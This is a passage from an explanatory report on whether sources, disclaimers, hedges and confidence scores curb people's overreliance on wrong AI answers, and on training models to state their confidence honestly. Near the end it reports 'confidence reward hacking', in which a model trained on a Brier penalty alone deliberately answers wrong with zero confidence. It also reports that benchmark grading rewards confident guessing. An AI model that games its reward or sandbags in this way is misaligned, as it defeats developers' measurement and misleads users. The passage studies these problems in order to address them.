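Sources can affect people who don't open them. Adding links to a bare wrong answer raised participants' average confidence from 4.9 to 5.4 out of 7, and most of them accepted the answer. Several participants wrote that the presence of links made Theta's answers more credible.

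Kim and colleagues also noticed that three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One stated that more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People accepted 70% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations and 83% of those with consistent ones. Only three questions had contradictory explanations, and the contradictions arose by chance, so other features of those questions may explain part of the difference. But people can see a contradiction without clicking anything, and a product could highlight it. Training a model to write more consistent explanations would remove this clue, which would be a loss unless the model also made fewer errors.

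### When a citation seems to support a wrong answer

In a later experiment, doctors could not leave the sources unopened. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, recruited 46 physicians in dermatology from 21 countries. Each answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone. After each answer, they saw the answer chosen by CORA, a system that searches clinical guidelines and a textbook and cites the passages it uses. They had to rate every cited passage as supporting or not supporting CORA's answer before keeping or changing their own. The software highlighted the relevant sentences, and the researchers hid the sources' names so that a famous textbook would not sway the ratings.

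Across 736 decisions, the physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 of their own wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones. Thirty-seven of the 46 physicians improved and one got worse. The published counts imply that CORA was right in 87.5% of the decisions, so the physicians would have scored higher by accepting all of CORA's answers.

Their reliance depended heavily on whether they thought a citation supported CORA's answer.

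| | At least one citation judged supportive | No citation judged supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Relative AI reliance: switched to CORA's right answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Relative self-reliance: kept their own right answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

Physicians who were right when CORA was wrong almost always kept their answer if the citations looked weak, but abandoned it in 15 of the 23 cases where a citation looked supportive.

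Relative self-reliance, the second row of the table, is based on only 48 of the 736 decisions because CORA was usually right. If two more physicians had kept their own answer when CORA gave a wrong one with apparent support, the figure would have been 43% instead of 35%. The 95% confidence intervals are 17% to 53% with apparent support and 79% to 100% without it. They don't overlap, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference, but its size is very uncertain.

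It is also unclear how much of the difference the citations caused. Chanda and colleagues compared cases by how physicians rated the citations after seeing CORA's answer, rather than assigning supportive and unsupportive citations at random. A physician who half-believed the answer may have read an ambiguous passage as supporting it, while one who was sure it was wrong may have dismissed the same passage. Either way, the physician's prior confidence would affect both the rating and the final decision. To isolate the effect of citations, researchers would have to randomly pair right and wrong answers with a passage that supports the answer, one that contradicts it, one that only matches its topic, or no passage. Chanda and colleagues call for experiments of this kind. Their study had no group that saw CORA's answers without citations, and none in which physicians reconsidered their own answers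 without help, so the overall gain in accuracy can't be credited to the citations either.

The physicians still had good reason to take apparent support seriously. On questions that three physicians rated, CORA was right 92.9% of the time when most of them saw a supportive citation and 65.8% when most did not. Relying more on answers that seemed well supported led physicians to correct 93 wrong answers and give up 15 right ones. In a clinic, however, taking 15 patients off the right treatment could outweigh 93 minor corrections.

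Chanda and colleagues suggest that the misleading passages were on topic but did not establish the answer. A passage can cover the right disease and drug without including the dose to give. The laptop rule would mislead the traveller in the same way, and highlighting its most relevant sentence would not help.

### When people doubt the answer but keep the text

A more detailed display could show which parts of an answer have no support. Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) built one, *PaperTrail*, for researchers who use a chatbot to work with scientific papers. It splits the chatbot's answers and the papers into separate claims, matches them, and marks both the claims that the papers don't support and the points that the answer leaves out.

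Twenty-six NASA researchers and engineers edited two AI-written drafts of about 300 words, one with PaperTrail and one with an ordinary interface that opened the cited passage. The first draft compared four papers on Mars exploration, and the second defended one of those papers against criticism.

| | Ordinary citations | PaperTrail |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the AI (1 to 7) | 4.22 | 3.68 |
| Similarity of final text to AI draft (0 to 1) | 0.73 | 0.75 |
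| Usability (average survey rating) | 5.05 | 4.48 |

PaperTrail made people trust the AI less, but they kept about as much of its text. Martin-Boyle and colleagues suggest that learning a new interface left people with less attention for editing. The participants were also unpaid volunteers with a guideline of 20 minutes per task, so they may not have had the energy to rewrite a technical draft even when they doubted it.

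However, the experiment measured reliance crudely, by how many words people changed, regardless of whether the changes fixed anything. Someone who corrected one false number would score close to 1, as would someone who overlooked it. The experiment therefore shows that PaperTrail did not lead to more rewriting, but it does not rule out that people with PaperTrail corrected more errors.

### Showing the evidence without the verdict

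In both of those studies, people saw the AI's answer together with its evidence. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) separated the two. They asked online workers to judge whether sentences from replies by Gemini, Google's chatbot, were factually accurate. An AI fact-checker searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict with a confidence score. Different groups saw different parts of this output, and a control group saw none of it.

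The main comparison covered 280 sentences on which the fact-checker was least confident. The fact-checker was correct about 60% of the time on these, and people working alone were correct 69.3% of the time. The group that saw only search results and selected quotations did best, at 73.3%, and was the only one to do significantly better than the control group.

The effect of the fact-checker's output depended on whether its verdict was right. On sentences where it was right, seeing only the quotations, without the verdict, raised people's accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%. Where it was wrong, they scored 64.0%, not significantly different from the 61.5% scored by people working alone. People who saw the full output, including the verdict, scored 84% to 86% when it was right but did significantly worse than people working alone when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. Search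 results without the selected quotations made no clear difference.

Withholding the verdict may have helped here because the verdict was so often wrong. Jain and colleagues chose these sentences for their high error rate and left the fact-checker to judge the rest alone. Across all 1,918 sentences, the fact-checker alone was right 87.7% of the time, and combining it with people who saw its quotations raised this to 91.3%. A chatbot could do something similar by answering directly when it is confident and showing quotations when it is not.

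When Jain and colleagues repeated the test with workers from the same pool, who by then had more practice, people without help had become much better at the task and the quotations no longer improved accuracy. Showing workers the full output with its confidence score now made them significantly worse. Most chatbot users are not practised fact-checkers, so they may be more like the workers in the first round. But those workers' job was to look for errors, while chatbot users usually just want an answer.

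A follow-up by Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, is less encouraging about catching errors. When people saw a model's two most likely answers with explanations, their accuracy on hard questions rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, mainly because they adopted correct suggestions rather than because they overrode wrong ones.

### The model chooses the sources

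A product team can make source links large, place them above the explanation or show the quoted sentence beside each claim. But the model and its search tool determine whether there is a source to show and whether it supports the claim.

Many chatbot answers have no source. Search Engine Journal reported figures from Similarweb, a web analytics company, showing that 6.8% of ChatGPT's answers to US desktop users in May 2026 included citations. The share was 22.6% for travel questions and 4.8% for education. According to Search Engine Land, ChatGPT answers from its training by default and searches the web in specific cases, such as when users ask for sources, when the question concerns recent events, or when the model lacks confidence. Searching when confidence is low is a weak safeguard against overreliance, because a model that is confident in a wrong answer is less likely to search. Its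 answer may then contain no links, even if it refers to "studies" or "experts".

Many of the sources a model cites may not support its answer. The physicians who rated CORA's citations judged 60.6% of the passages supportive, and 19.8% of the answers had no supportive passage. These figures come from a single research system running on Llama 4 Scout, an open model now well behind the best ones, so newer models may cite more accurately. But the questions were favourable to CORA, because Chanda and colleagues used only those for which its search tool classified the evidence it found as sufficient, which were fewer than half of the original set.

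More detailed displays also depend on AI. PaperTrail used Gemini 2.5 Pro to extract claims from the papers. In tests against two existing collections of scientific claims, its extraction method found 88% of the listed claims in one and 62% in the other, although the second list was unreliable. If such a system misses a claim in a paper, it may wrongly mark a correct statement as unsupported.

Giving a model sources can also make its answers more accurate, which helps even users who never open them. Chanda and colleagues tested five models on dermatology cases published after the models' training. Where the search tool found enough evidence, retrieval raised GPT-5's accuracy from 77.1% to 80.5% and raised the accuracy of Gemma 3, a much weaker model, from 37.5% to 60.2%. Retrieval lowers the error rate, *e*, whereas visible links are meant to lower wrong-answer acceptance, *a*. If a company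 adds web search and links at the same time, its users may make fewer mistakes even if the links have no effect.

Chanda and colleagues propose testing displays that warn users when a search found little, or that show whether a passage proves the answer or is only about the same subject. Either display would need a model that can judge this reliably. The traveller would learn more from "I found a rule about laptops but nothing about power banks" than from a prominent link to the laptop page.

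## Do people rely less on a wrong answer when told the system may be unsure?

People usually rely less on an AI system's answer when it comes with a sign of doubt, but they often rely less on right answers too. A sign of doubt is easier to use than a source because the user doesn't have to open anything, but it contains no facts about the question. At best it shows which answers to check, so its value depends on how often it appears on the wrong ones.

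### Four signals and where they come from

| Signal | What the traveller might see | What produces it |
|---|---|---|
| Standing disclaimer | "AI can make mistakes" under every reply | The interface layer alone |
| Highlighted words | "switched off" shaded in red | The interface layer, using probabilities from the model |
| Confidence score | "62% confident" beside the reply | The interface layer, using a number from the model |
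| Hedge | "I'm not sure, but I think it can go in the hold" | The model layer, or a system prompt that asks for hedges |

The same disclaimer appears under every reply, so it can make the traveller warier in general but can't single out the reply about the power bank. The other three can vary from reply to reply, and all depend on an estimate of the model's uncertainty.

Highlighting usually relies on the probability that a language model computes for each token (a word or piece of a word) as it writes. A low probability may mean that the model is unsure of a fact, or only that it could have phrased the sentence in several ways. Some companies don't release these probabilities. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, could get them for GPT-4.1 but not for GPT-5 or GPT-5.5. Without them, a product team can ask the model in a separate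 request how sure it is.

### Disclaimers and highlighting compared

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, compared two of these signals. They recruited 400 US adults online and dropped three who failed attention checks. Each person answered two logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance test, and estimated from photographs how many chickpeas were in one jar (403) and how many jellybeans were in another (856). They answered each question alone, then again after seeing advice from GPT-4o, and could earn a small bonus for good answers at either stage.

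Bo and colleagues prepared the advice beforehand so that they could control its quality. On the LSAT questions it was wrong half the time. On the jars it ranged from far too low to far too high. They randomly assigned each person to one of four versions:

- Plain advice gave an answer and an explanation.
- The disclaimer version added a sentence reminding people to verify the information, because the system might not know their full context.
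- The highlighting version shaded unlikely tokens. Those to which the model gave a probability below about 37% were red, and those between 37% and 61% were pink.
- The last version left out the final answer, so people had to work it out from the explanation. This adds effort without signalling doubt, much like the hints in the Turkish school trial.

The analysis covered only cases where the person's first answer differed from the advice. It used two rates that resemble relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance but are broader. Relative self-reliance, as defined earlier, counts only people whose first answer was right. Bo and colleagues' version also includes people whose first answer was wrong but different from the AI's wrong answer, and it counts keeping that answer as a success. Only 36% of first answers to the LSAT questions were right, so many cases probably involved two wrong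 answers. For the jars, advice only had to be closer to the truth than the person's own guess to count as helpful.

Bo and colleagues also divided the rate at which people followed helpful advice by the rate at which they followed unhelpful advice. A ratio of 1 means people followed both equally often, and a higher ratio means they were more selective. For the jars, people count as following the advice in the table if they moved more than halfway towards it.

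| | Plain advice | Disclaimer | Highlighting | Answer left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSAT: followed helpful advice | 66% | 71% | 52% | 58% |
| LSAT: resisted unhelpful advice | 44% | 56% | 62%* | 63%* |
| LSAT: ratio | 1.17 | 1.62* | 1.35 | 1.54 |
| Jars: followed helpful advice | 80% | 74% | 80% | 45% |
| Jars: resisted unhelpful advice | 39% | 47% | 42% | 55%* |
| Jars: ratio | 1.32 | 1.38 | 1.37 | 1.01 |

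(An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference from plain advice.)

On the LSAT questions, only the disclaimer significantly improved the ratio. People who saw it followed good advice slightly more often and bad advice less often, though neither change was significant by itself. Highlighting led people to follow bad advice less often. They also seemed to follow good advice less often, but that change could be due to chance (p = 0.1).

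If the effect is real, highlighting would be a poor choice for an accurate chatbot. When good and bad advice are equally common, people with plain advice make the right choice in 55% of disagreements and people with highlighting in 57%. If the AI were right in nine out of ten disagreements and people behaved the same way, the figures would be 64% with plain advice and 53% with highlighting.

The evidence for the disclaimer is also weaker than it looks. The disclaimer did not significantly improve the ratio on the jars under any of three definitions of following the advice: any movement towards it, movement past halfway, or near-complete adoption. With three alternative versions, Bo and colleagues ran twelve tests of the ratio across the two tasks and did not correct for the number of tests. The one positive result had a p-value of 0.04, which could easily occur by chance in twelve tests.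 Final accuracy on the LSAT questions was 46% overall and did not differ significantly between versions.

Any benefit might fade as people see the disclaimer more often. Each participant saw it four times in about ten minutes, whereas a regular chatbot user might see a disclaimer thousands of times. Bo and colleagues expect disclaimers to work best for new or occasional users, before "alarm fatigue" sets in.

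Highlighting had other drawbacks. People spent longer on the advice and rated it as less accurate and less helpful. On the LSAT questions, their confidence rose more after they wrongly followed or wrongly rejected the advice than after they made a good decision. Bo and colleagues did not explain how the software chose which words to shade. They note that other researchers have had better results by highlighting the words a user is most likely to need to edit.

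### Hedges in the model's own sentence

A hedge is harder to skip than a line at the bottom of the screen because it is part of the answer. Before their experiment on sources, some of the same researchers tested hedges with 404 people (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024, *I'm Not Sure, But*). Participants answered eight yes-or-no medical questions and could look things up elsewhere. One group had no AI, and the other three saw replies from a fictional AI search engine that was wrong on half of the questions. Of those three groups, one saw no hedges, one saw first-person hedges such as "I'm not sure, but it seems" on half the replies, and one saw impersonal hedges such as "There is uncertainty, but it seems".

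When the AI hedged in the first person, people were less confident in its answers, agreed with them less often and gave more correct answers themselves. According to an unplanned follow-up analysis, this gain in accuracy came from people accepting fewer wrong answers, though they still accepted some. Impersonal hedges had similar but weaker effects that were not statistically significant.

Kim and colleagues placed the hedges at random, so a hedge was no more likely to appear on a wrong reply than on a right one. Accuracy still rose because the AI was right on only half of the yes-or-no questions, which is no better than a coin toss. People lost nothing on average by ignoring it, and gained whenever a hedge led them to look up the answer. With an AI that was right 95% of the time, most random hedges would fall on right answers, and some users would abandon those answers. The experiment shows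 that people react to first-person hedges, but not that hedging makes an accurate chatbot safer.

Microsoft recommends first-person hedges in its design guidance as a possible way to reduce overreliance. It also warns that such measures can backfire and advises developers to test them with their system's actual users.

The wording of a hedge can change people's behaviour a great deal. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports how often people chose to rely on an answer that began with various phrases:

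| Opening phrase | People who relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm not entirely sure, maybe it's" | 8% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I would answer it's" | 68% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

All the figures are multiples of four, which suggests about 25 responses per phrase, so the difference between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" may be due to chance. The difference between admitting doubt and claiming moderate confidence is much too large to dismiss that way. People almost never rely on an answer that opens by admitting doubt, so they would probably not use a right answer that opened this way.

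### The same hedge in another language

Hedges also affect reliance differently in different languages. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, recruited 45 bilingual speakers for each pairing of English with French, German or Japanese. Using a method from *Rel-A.I* (2024), they showed participants difficult geography questions, each with only the beginning of a reply, such as "I think it's...". Participants chose whether to rely on the reply or look up the answer. Each person saw half the questions in English and half in their other language.

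People relied on strongly confident openings 66% of the time in English, 55% in French, 62% in German and 79% in Japanese. People also relied more on hedged openings in Japanese than in English. Japanese speakers routinely hedge more, so they may see a hedge as a weaker sign that the answer is doubtful.

The models also hedged more in Japanese than in English. When Rathi and colleagues prompted GPT-4o to state its certainty while answering exam questions, 59% of its Japanese phrases expressed weak certainty, while 96% of its English phrases expressed moderate or strong certainty. Counting hedges alone would overstate how well Japanese users were protected, because GPT-4o was wrong in 15% of the Japanese answers that it stated with strong confidence, compared with 11% of the English ones, and people trusted these confident phrases more in Japanese.

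Rathi and colleagues multiplied the error rate by the reliance rate to estimate how often a person would accept a confidently worded wrong answer, and got 11.7% in Japanese and 7.5% in English. These estimates are rough because the error rates come from exam questions and the reliance rates from geography questions. GPT-4o is also an old model now. Even so, a company that tests its hedges only in English could badly misjudge how they work in other languages.

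### What the model's confidence is and what readers think it is

Readers form an impression of how sure a model is even when it doesn't hedge. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared that impression with the model's own confidence, using GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 for multiple-choice questions and GPT-4o for trivia.

To make the comparison, the researchers first recorded the probability that the model gave to each option in a multiple-choice question. They then had the model explain its preferred answer. Finally, they showed people the question and the explanation, without the probability, and asked how likely the answer was to be right. For trivia questions, they measured the model's confidence by asking it whether its own answer was true and using the probability it gave to "true". In one illustration, the model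 is 46% confident in its answer, while the reader thinks the answer is 95% likely to be right.

In two experiments with 301 people, Steyvers and colleagues found a calibration gap, which is the difference between the model's confidence in its answers and readers' confidence in them. Readers generally thought the answers were more accurate than they were. The study also found a discrimination gap, meaning that the model's probabilities distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than readers did. Longer explanations raised readers' confidence even when the answers were no more accurate.

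In the second experiment, the researchers prompted the models to write each explanation at three lengths and to open it with words expressing low, medium or high confidence. Both gaps narrowed when the wording matched the model's confidence. The models therefore had useful information about their own errors that their usual explanations did not convey.

However, the researchers chose questions spread across the whole range of model confidence, and the models got only 50% to 63% of them right. Doubtful answers were therefore far more common than they would be in ordinary use. Readers also mostly judged answers rather than acting on them, so the experiment provides little evidence about how many wrong answers they would have accepted.

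The difference between calibration and discrimination matters for any product that displays confidence. Suppose a chatbot is right 70% of the time and labels every reply "70% confident". It is perfectly calibrated, but the label doesn't help users find the wrong replies because it is always the same. Another chatbot might label its right replies "95%" and its wrong ones "80%". It is overconfident, but a user who learned to distrust any reply labeled below 90% would catch every error.

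### Hedges on the wrong answers

Poelitz and colleagues tested how much it matters that hedges are placed correctly. In their puzzle, a person sees a target pattern and describes the pieces it needs, and an AI picks the pieces from a set of 24 and places them. The person can't see what the AI has done. If the person asks for the pink spiral piece, the AI may choose the wrong one of two pink spirals and report only that it has placed the piece.

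The researchers took recorded games in which GPT-4.1 had placed the pieces, and 210 people in Britain judged its moves. For each move, they could accept it, undo it, ask the AI to explain or verify it, or give a more specific instruction. GPT-4.1 had picked the wrong piece about 64% of the time. Different groups saw different versions of the same moves:

| What people saw | Right moves accepted | Wrong moves accepted |
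|---|---|---|
| Original message | 79% | 78% |
| Precise description of the chosen piece | 79% | 57% |
| Description, with hedges only on wrong moves | 74% | 36% |
| Description, with hedges based on the model's uncertainty | 60% | 50% |
| Original message and a view of the board | 65% | 30% |

With the original message, people could not tell right moves from wrong ones. The precise description prevented many errors without expressing doubt, because people could compare the piece described with the one they had asked for. A chatbot can similarly state what its answer assumes. If it said it was applying the laptop rule to the power bank, the traveller might spot the mistake.

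For the third row, the researchers used the answer key to place hedges on about half of the wrong moves and none of the right ones. People who saw these hedges accepted the hedged moves 34% of the time, compared with 59% for people who saw only the description, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.014). They did about as well as people who could see the board.

A real product has no answer key, so the fourth row is closer to what a company could build. Here the researchers added a hedge whenever the model, queried separately, spread its probability estimates widely over the possible pieces. Of the 42 moves hedged this way, 29 (69%) were wrong. About 64% of all the moves were wrong, so hedges placed at random would have done almost as well.

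| Moves accepted | Description only | With the model's own hedges |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong, with a hedge | 57% | 41% |
| Wrong, without a hedge | 56% | 62% |
| Right, with a hedge | 87% | 49% |
| Right, without a hedge | 69% | 72% |

The experiment leaves open whether hedging some replies makes people trust the unhedged ones more. If it does, people would accept more of the errors that the hedges miss. In the second row, acceptance of these errors rose from 56% to 62%, but the rise was not statistically significant. With the perfectly placed hedges, acceptance of wrong moves that had no hedge fell from 51% to 37%.

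Poelitz and colleagues conclude that poorly placed hedges can do more harm than good. The fall from 87% to 49% on right moves is consistent with this, but it comes from only 13 moves, and the researchers did not test it separately. Compared with the description alone, the model's own hedges made the AI sound much less confident but did not significantly change how often people accepted wrong moves or how well they told right moves from wrong ones. The stronger finding is that these hedges were significantly worse than perfectly placed ones at helping people tell right moves from wrong ones. All these results concern people's stated reactions to recordings, not their behaviour in a live game.

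The model's uncertainty predicted errors poorly, partly because it reflected only some causes of error. When the researchers made instructions vaguer, GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 all became less certain and less accurate. When they added look-alike pieces, accuracy fell sharply but certainty barely changed, because the models often chose a single wrong look-alike. A chatbot that confuses the rule for laptops with the rule for power banks may be making the same kind of mistake, without the uncertainty that would lead it to hedge.

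### Can users learn to correct a misleading score?

If a chatbot is always overconfident, users might learn to discount its claims. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, tested this with 200 people. In each of 50 rounds, participants watched coloured dots for one second, saw an AI's answer about which colour had the most dots and its confidence in that answer, and judged whether the answer was right. Each colour had the same number of dots, so people could do well only by learning what the AI's confidence meant. After each round, they found out whether their judgment was correct, and they earned a cent if it was.

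The AI was right half the time in all four groups. In the first group, the AI's confidence scores centred on about 73% when it was right and 27% when it was wrong. Of the next two groups, one saw scores that were too high and the other saw scores that were too low. The last group saw reversed scores, so high confidence meant that the AI was probably wrong.

| Scores | Correct judgements, rounds 1–10 | Correct judgements, rounds 41–50 |
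|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% |

People learned to correct for overconfidence within a few minutes. At first they believed 62% of the overconfident AI's wrong verdicts, but by the end they believed only 19%. Reversed scores were much harder to correct for. Among people who saw them, 44% had failed to learn the pattern by the later rounds, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other groups.

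Learning was unusually easy in this experiment. Even when the scores were too high, they separated right answers from wrong ones so well that someone who understood them perfectly could have judged the AI correctly 97% of the time. With practice, users can learn to adjust for scores like these. But if a model is equally confident in its right and wrong answers, as GPT-4.1 was on the moves in the hedging experiment, practice can't help users tell them apart by the model's confidence.

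Participants also needed immediate feedback on whether each verdict was right. Li and Steyvers expect learning to be harder when feedback is late or missing, as it often is with a chatbot. A company can't excuse overconfident scores by assuming that users will adjust, unless the product also shows users whether its answers were right. Coding tools may come closest to providing this feedback, since faulty code often fails soon after someone runs it.

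Even a well-understood confidence score may not improve decisions. Poelitz and colleagues cite an experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which people sensibly accepted high-confidence recommendations more often than low-confidence ones, but made no better decisions overall. The cases that were hard for the AI were also hard for them. A traveller who sees that the AI is "55% confident" about a rule still has to find out what the rule is.

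### How accurate and how rare a signal must be

A signal that an answer may be wrong prevents errors only if it appears mainly on wrong answers, users notice and understand it, and it is rare enough that they keep taking it seriously. These requirements become harder to meet as models improve, because there are more right answers to flag by mistake.

Poelitz and colleagues calculated what would happen if a model hedged whenever its uncertainty was above its usual level. When the puzzles were presented as images, the rule worked best for GPT-5.5, which would hedge on 68% of wrong moves but also on 41% of right ones. The table shows how a signal of the same quality would perform in a chatbot with a 5% error rate, compared with a hypothetical signal that catches just as many errors but marks only 2% of right replies.

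| In 1,000 replies, 50 of them wrong | Signal of the same quality | More selective signal |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong replies with a hedge | 34 | 34 |
| Right replies with a hedge | 390 | 19 |
| Share of hedges that mark an error | 8% | 64% |

With the first signal, more than four in ten replies would include a hedge, and 92% of those hedges would be on correct replies. Even if users rejected every wrong reply that was hedged, they would avoid only 34 errors. If they also abandoned just one in ten of the correct replies that were hedged, they would lose 39 right answers. Users would probably also learn to ignore hedges that were so often needless, and the signal would then work no better than a standing disclaimer. With the second signal, users who checked every hedged reply would find an error in nearly two out of three, so they would have good reason to keep checking.

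A product team can make a signal more noticeable and set how much uncertainty triggers it. A higher threshold produces fewer false alarms but misses more errors, so a team might reasonably accept more false alarms about drug doses than about film trivia. But changing the threshold can't improve how well the underlying uncertainty estimate separates right answers from wrong ones, which depends on the model and its training.

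Even the more selective signal would leave 16 wrong replies in every thousand without a hedge. Rathi and colleagues note that people tend to rely on plain statements even more than on ones that claim certainty, so users would probably accept most of those 16.

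## Can a model be trained to state its doubts accurately?

Researchers have trained small models to state their doubts much more accurately, but the improvement shrinks on unfamiliar tasks. In the latest tests, leading models still answered many questions they would have done better to decline. Hedges and low confidence scores help users only if they appear mainly on wrong answers, but ordinary training pushes models to sound sure.

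### Why training rewards a confident guess

A language model first learns to predict text, a stage called pretraining. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) show mathematically that even if this text contained no errors, the model would still invent facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear exactly once, the researchers expect the pretrained model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Models rarely get country capitals wrong, because the training text repeats them so often.

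A model could say "I don't know" when it lacks an answer. But developers choose between versions of a model partly by their scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, and most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else. Suppose a question asks for a person's birthday and the model has no information about it. A random date will be right about once in 365 tries, so guessing scores 1/365 of a point on average, while "I don't know" scores zero. Under this grading, any guess with some chance of being right scores better on average than "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave partial credit.

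*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the work, gives an example from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered nearly all of them and was wrong more than three-quarters of the time. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer. Yet o4-mini scored slightly higher on accuracy, the figure that developers usually advertise.

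Developers also train chatbots on people's judgements of which replies are better, which may have the same effect. *LACIE* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024) cites research that found models trained this way were worse calibrated than models that had only been pretrained, and attributed the difference to raters marking down hedged replies.

### Making wrong answers cost something

The obvious remedy is to subtract points for errors, as some school exams do. Kalai and colleagues choose the penalty so that answering pays only above a chosen level of confidence, *t*:

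- a right answer scores 1
- "I don't know" scores 0
- a wrong answer scores −t/(1 − t)

If the model's chance of being right is *p*, its average score for answering is p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t), which is above zero exactly when *p* is greater than *t*.

If t = 0.75, the penalty is 3 points. (The 2025 paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3, as does the 2026 version.) For a model that is 70% sure, the expected score from answering is 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 points, so it should decline. At 80%, the expected score is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points, so it should answer. Under ordinary grading, it would answer in both cases.

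No single threshold suits every question. Kalai and colleagues point out that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the weight limit of a lift. They therefore propose stating the scoring rule in each question, which they call an open rubric. A model that can estimate its chance of being right should then guess freely when errors carry no penalty and decline more often as the penalty rises. When the instructions stated the scoring rule, GPT-5-mini overtook o4-mini on accuracy, so it had earlier declined some questions it could have answered correctly.

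They also want these rules added to the benchmarks developers already compete on. Separate tests for invented facts exist, but a developer has little reason to improve on them if doing so lowers the scores customers see.

A weakness of the proposal, which the 2026 paper partly acknowledges, is that people rarely state a confidence threshold when they ask a chatbot something. The traveller with the power bank won't add that a wrong answer loses three points. A model could learn to decline to answer when the prompt states a penalty but still guess confidently in ordinary conversation.

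### Rewarding an honest number

The threshold rule teaches a model when to answer. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, instead trained a model to give an answer together with a number for its confidence. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many responses and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Their score was:

reward = correct − (q − correct)²

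Here "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *q* is the model's stated confidence, from 0 to 1. The squared term is the Brier penalty, which comes from a 1950 method of grading weather forecasts. When *q* is 0.9, the penalty is 0.01 for a right answer and 0.81 for a wrong one.

Suppose the model's answer has a 60% chance of being right:

| Stated confidence | Expected penalty | Expected reward |
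|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| 0.6 | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| 0.8 | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| 1.0 | 0.40 | 0.20 |

The model's expected reward here is highest when it states its true chance of being right, *p*, whatever that chance is. If it states a confidence of *q*, the expected penalty is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which equals p(1 − p) + (q − p)². The first term doesn't depend on *q*, and the second is smallest, at zero, when q = p. An honest model's expected reward is therefore p − p(1 − p), or p². Because this rises with *p*, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

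Damani and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, using 20,000 questions that required combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions so the model would often have good reason to be unsure. They then tried the trained model on six other sets of questions covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense.

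| | Before training | Trained on right or wrong only | Trained with Brier penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training task: accuracy | 39.7% | 63.0% | 62.1% |
| Training task: calibration error | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| Training task: telling right from wrong | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| New tasks: accuracy | 53.3% | 53.9% | 56.2% |
| New tasks: calibration error | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| New tasks: telling right from wrong | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.68 |

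Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, so 0.37 means that the model's confidence was off by an average of 37 percentage points. "Telling right from wrong" is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. The model trained only on whether its answers were right scored 0.50, the same as a coin toss, so displaying its confidence would not have helped users decide which answers to check.

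The Brier penalty almost completely corrected the model's calibration on the training task and lowered accuracy by about one point. But its score of 0.69 for telling right answers from wrong ones is still modest. Given one of each, the model would be more confident in the wrong answer about three times in ten. On new tasks its confidence was also off by 21 points on average, so a user who saw "80% confident" could not assume the answer had an 80% chance of being right.

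Training a second model to grade the first one's answers worked nearly as well on the original task (0.66) but worse on new ones (0.58 to 0.60), and it requires running two models. In a separate experiment on mathematics, showing the model written examples of how to analyse its own uncertainty before the main training gave the best calibration but made the model noticeably less accurate on other subjects.

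### When failing on purpose pays

The balance between the two parts of the reward matters. Suppose a developer dropped the point for a right answer and kept only the Brier penalty. A model that stated 60% confidence and was right 60% of the time would lose 0.24 on average. If it instead gave an answer that was certain to be wrong and stated zero confidence, it would be perfectly calibrated and lose nothing.

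In *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) call this confidence reward hacking and produced it in practice. They compared over a dozen reward functions on three small models. The table shows the accuracy of one of the models, Qwen 2.5 3B, on questions that were missing some of their source documents.

| What the reward counted | Easy | Medium | Hard |
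|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Right answers minus the Brier penalty | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Right answers minus twice the Brier penalty | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Brier penalty only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

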